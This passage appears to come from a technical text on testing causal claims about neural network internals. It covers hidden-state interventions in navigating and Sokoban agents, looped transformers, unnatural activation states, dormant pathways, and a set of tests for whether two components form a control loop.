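Li and colleagues tested whether the components of the hidden state that correlate with behaviour also cause it. They used canonical correlation analysis, which pairs each direction in the hidden state with a feature of the agent's route so that the two correlate as strongly as possible. They took a hidden state from an agent that had settled on a good route and expressed it in these directions. They then replaced some of the values with random numbers, converted the result back into a hidden state, and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode.

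| Starting hidden state | Typical time to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| No memory | About 250 steps |
| The complete settled state | About 50 steps |
| Top directions kept, all others randomised | About 50 steps |
| Top directions randomised, all others kept | About 250 steps |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information in the top directions. Randomising the other directions also serves as a control, because it shows that randomising a large part of the state does not by itself remove the advantage. The agent also got better, which is more convincing than damage because few arbitrary changes would save an agent 200 steps of exploration. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), an earlier study of similar agents, disturbed the ten directions most correlated with behaviour. This doubled the length of the agents'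 paths and halved their success rate, but many kinds of damage could have the same effect.

The table gives the peaks of the distributions, not averages, and this test covers only mazes and one type of recurrent network. The test also doesn't establish whether an internal loop maintains the route. The top directions might store the route passively, or a recurrent loop might actively maintain it. The environment could also maintain it, because an agent that starts on the right route receives the observations that go with that route. The experiment changed many components together, once, at the start of an episode, and all three mechanisms would produce the same result. Distinguishing them would require changing individual components after the agent had settled, with and without replayed observations.

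### A plan in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent with three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times per move. They counted a plan as causally represented if a simple model could predict the agent's future moves from its hidden state and changing that state changed the moves to match the new plan.

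They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way a box or the agent would next leave it. To test a probe with weights p, they made the smallest change to the hidden state h that raised the probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p (α − p·h)/|p|²

The intervention also set the probe's outputs for the other directions to zero. A value of α that was too small often had no effect on the agent's behavior, and one that was too large could make the agent act at random.

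| Probe | Accuracy (F1 score) | Moves changed as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

In the best case, an intervention counts as a success if any alternative direction worked without making the level obviously unsolvable. The last two probes predicted fairly well, but editing the hidden state along them seldom changed what the agent did. Even with the box probe, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped intervening. They suspected this was partly because they had edited only one square, while the rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan.

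The plan was simpler than the probes suggested. The hidden state has 96 channels, each with one value per square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of these channels, which they call "path channels", directly mark where the agent or a box will move and in which direction. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the older probe. The probe had also put weight on channels that only correlated with the plan.

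The ablation was unusually careful. It set a channel's previous value to zero but let the network recompute the channel from the current observation, which removed the channel's memory while keeping its activity fairly normal. Ablating all 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while ablating the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Ablating a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

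The 2025 study also traced how the plan grows. Small grids of recurrent weights, called kernels, copy a planned move from one square to the next, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along a path until the path disappears. Multiplying these kernels by 1.4 helped the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

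One of their tests cut a feedback loop. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, only one soon remained active. When the researchers zeroed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They demonstrated this on a single constructed level, but found the same pattern of inhibition in four other trained networks. This result is good evidence for a closed cycle. However, the cycle amplifies a small difference between two channels, whereas a control loop would hold some variable steady.

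### Overwritten answers that come back

A looped transformer is a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing each word, so its passes resemble the steps of a recurrent agent. In September 2026, Wang and Reid tested one such model, Ouro, which makes four passes, or loops. They used prompts whose answers depended on an unstated concept, such as a country. Partway through the model's computation, they replaced the activations for that concept with activations for another, and counted a success if the answer changed to match.

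Clamping the new concept in all of the last three loops succeeded in 38% of 192 trials. Clamping it only in loop 2, 3 or 4 succeeded in 21%, 29% and 25% respectively. These three results are too close to rank with confidence, but the failures in loops 2 and 4 had different causes. After a failed change in loop 2, the new answer typically reached seventh place among all possible words, then fell to 44th by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first because the later loops had worked it out again from the prompt. When the change came only in loop 4, no later loop could undo it, but the original answer was already so well established that the new one typically got no higher than 11th.

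The same model restored some of the information that the researchers removed. Removing the direction for one concept in loop 2 left all 42 answers correct. Removing the ten directions that best described the state in that loop left only 6 correct, while removing ten random directions had little effect. A researcher who removed only the single direction would have wrongly concluded that the activity in loop 2 did not affect the answers.

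Such a recovery can look like regulation, but the model may instead be recomputing the variable from its input. Wang and Reid show this in a second model, Huginn, which receives the encoded prompt again at each of its 16 passes. The answer to a question stayed readable through all of them, as it would if the model were holding it in memory. When the researchers removed the prompt from the eighth pass onward, the answer's typical rank fell from 11th to 2,749th in one pass, and soon to chance. When they substituted a different prompt partway through, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests.

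A component of the agent's hidden state may also return after a push because the next observation overwrites it. Repeating the push at every step reveals this, because an overwritten component stays displaced, as a decaying one does. In the example loop, h₂ instead builds up and cancels the pushes.

### Combinations that never occur naturally

Replacing only one component of a hidden state can create a state that the network never produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from its center. They prove that enough replacements will produce such unnatural states for any shape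 except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also found unnatural states after three common types of intervention on language models.

Whether this departure matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the rest of the network does not respond to it, and pernicious if it activates a mechanism that ordinary runs never use. The earlier component that receives 5(h₁ − h₂) shows how a departure can be pernicious. In ordinary runs, h₁ and h₂ are nearly identical, so the component receives almost no input. Raising h₁ alone by 1 increases that input by 5, an effect that plays no part in how the agent normally works.

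Changing h₁ and h₂ together would keep the state natural, but the test would no longer isolate h₁. Running both tests is often worthwhile. If changing h₁ alone has an effect but changing h₁ and h₂ together does not, the agent probably does not rely on that effect in ordinary runs.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero but connects to the output. The third copies the input and determines the output. Suppose the second unit's connection to the output has a weight of 2 and the third's has a weight of 1. The researcher takes the direction that combines the first two units equally and sets the activation along it to its value from a run where the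 input is 1 higher. This raises both units by 0.5, so the second unit raises the output by 1, exactly as replacing the third unit's value would. The direction therefore seems to carry the input to the output, although neither of its units does so in ordinary runs.

To check for this illusion, the researcher splits the direction into a part that affects the rest of the network and a part that doesn't, then repeats the replacement with only the first part. If most of the effect remains, the illusion is unlikely. In the example, no effect would remain, because the silent unit has the same value in every run. In a recurrent agent, a part counts as having no effect only if it doesn't change any later hidden state or action, including through the environment.

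Another warning sign is that replacing part of a layer's output has a larger effect than replacing all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a language model in which replacing one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole output increased it by 8%. But a direction that had passed the checks also had a larger effect than the whole output, so this sign is not conclusive. Some researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

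To test how well researchers can detect the problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them. Checking how far an intervention moved the hidden state from those in ordinary runs was a very poor way to detect this dependence. On a task about gendered pronouns, successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were, by two standard measures.

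Liu and Chen's test of the later layers worked better. It held each later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. If the success is genuine, the decision should remain. When the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, the test gave a wrong success a higher score than a genuine one 82 to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, and detecting such cases remains an unsolved problem.

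The researchers planted these pathways, so the results show what can happen but not how often. In two families of unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In another model, when the researchers kept the search away from the directions most likely to be genuine, about 30% of successes on one task depended on such units. The risk was greatest when an algorithm searched for the direction with the desired effect. When the more visible kinds of planted pathway were present, 81 to 100% of the successes from such searches on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing the component before the test, for instance by regression on separate runs, instead of searching for any direction that works.

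### Compensation and joint changes

Testing components one at a time can miss redundant ones, because removing one of two components that carry the same signal may change nothing. It can also exaggerate a component's importance. Suppose a unit's excitatory connection to itself balances an inhibitory input. Cutting only the self-connection leaves the inhibition unopposed and may stop the agent from working, while removing the whole unit may do little. As with the lesions of Seth's evolved agents, removing a unit does not show what any one of its connections does.

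Testing pairs of components helps with both problems. The researcher measures the effect of changing A, of changing B and of changing both, and subtracts the first two effects from the last. A result that clearly differs from zero means the effect of one depends on the other. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs, so it makes sense to test them only where adding up single effects gives poor predictions. Erramilli found that including interactions improved predictions for a naming task in the language model GPT-2, where some parts act as backups for others. For refusals in a larger model, adding up single effects explained 98.3% of the variation, and including pairs did not detectably improve predictions.

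Neuroscientists face a related problem because their stimulation is often too broad. In optogenetics, they make neurons sensitive to light, then use light to switch them on or off. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) points out that shining light on a wide area usually affects several neurons at once, and any of them may have caused the response in another cell. If the light always raises the activity of neurons A and C by the same amount, and only C drives neuron B, the results are equally consistent with A driving B.

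Pushing a direction in an agent's hidden state has the same drawback, since it changes every unit that contributes to the direction. The solution is to push A and C randomly and independently, so that a regression of B's response on both pushes assigns the effect to C. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using optogenetic stimulation this way, as an instrumental variable. In simulations of a whole fly brain, the method gave the right direct effects where ordinary regression would be biased, but it needed a lot of data because each neuron could affect so many others. Starting from the known wiring made it far more efficient. In an agent, the Jacobian could serve the same purpose as the wiring.

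Changing several components together can reduce the number of interventions needed when only a few components matter. In a test with 32 possible intervention locations, four accounted for 98.4% of the squared effects. Erramilli recovered the pattern well from 12 interventions that each changed several locations, instead of testing all 32 separately.

### A minimum set of tests for a loop

A claim that h₁ and h₂ form a control loop needs at least four tests. The table gives the results for the example loop, except for the test in the last row, which requires a complete agent.

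| Test | Procedure | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each link | Push h₁ by 1 and measure h₂ one step later, then push h₂ and measure h₁ | h₂ rises by 0.2, and h₁ falls by 0.5 |
| The closed cycle | Push h₁ by 1 and measure h₁ two steps later, with h₂ free and with h₂ held at its undisturbed values | 0.15 with h₂ free, 0.25 with h₂ held |
| The cycle cut | Apply a lasting disturbance of 1 with the cycle intact and with one link cut | After 20 steps, h₁ is within 0.03 of zero with the cycle intact and at 2 with it cut |
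| Behaviour | Cut the same link in the running agent | The agent fails in the way the claim predicts, but not after an equally large cut elsewhere |

The test of the closed cycle checks that the two links work in sequence. The difference of −0.1 is the product of the links, 0.2 and −0.5, so h₁ does affect itself through h₂. In a larger network, both links might be real while a third component cancels their combined effect.

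Cutting a link distinguishes regulation from other kinds of feedback. This applies the comparison used earlier to find a controlled variable to a particular link. The Sokoban agent's competing channels would pass the tests of the links and of the closed cycle but fail this one, because a push that favors one channel has a larger effect when their cycle is intact than when it is cut. A loop can also pass the first three tests and fail the last if the agent's task does not depend on the variable or if another mechanism takes over when the link is cut.

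For an internal loop, the first three tests should use replayed observations, so that feedback can't pass through the environment. For a loop through the environment, the agent has to run freely, and the researcher cuts the loop by replaying only the observations of the controlled variable.

It also helps to cut the link in two ways, once by setting its weight to zero and once by feeding the receiver the sender's values from an undisturbed run. The two methods put the network into different unnatural states, so an effect that appears with both is less likely to be an artifact of either.
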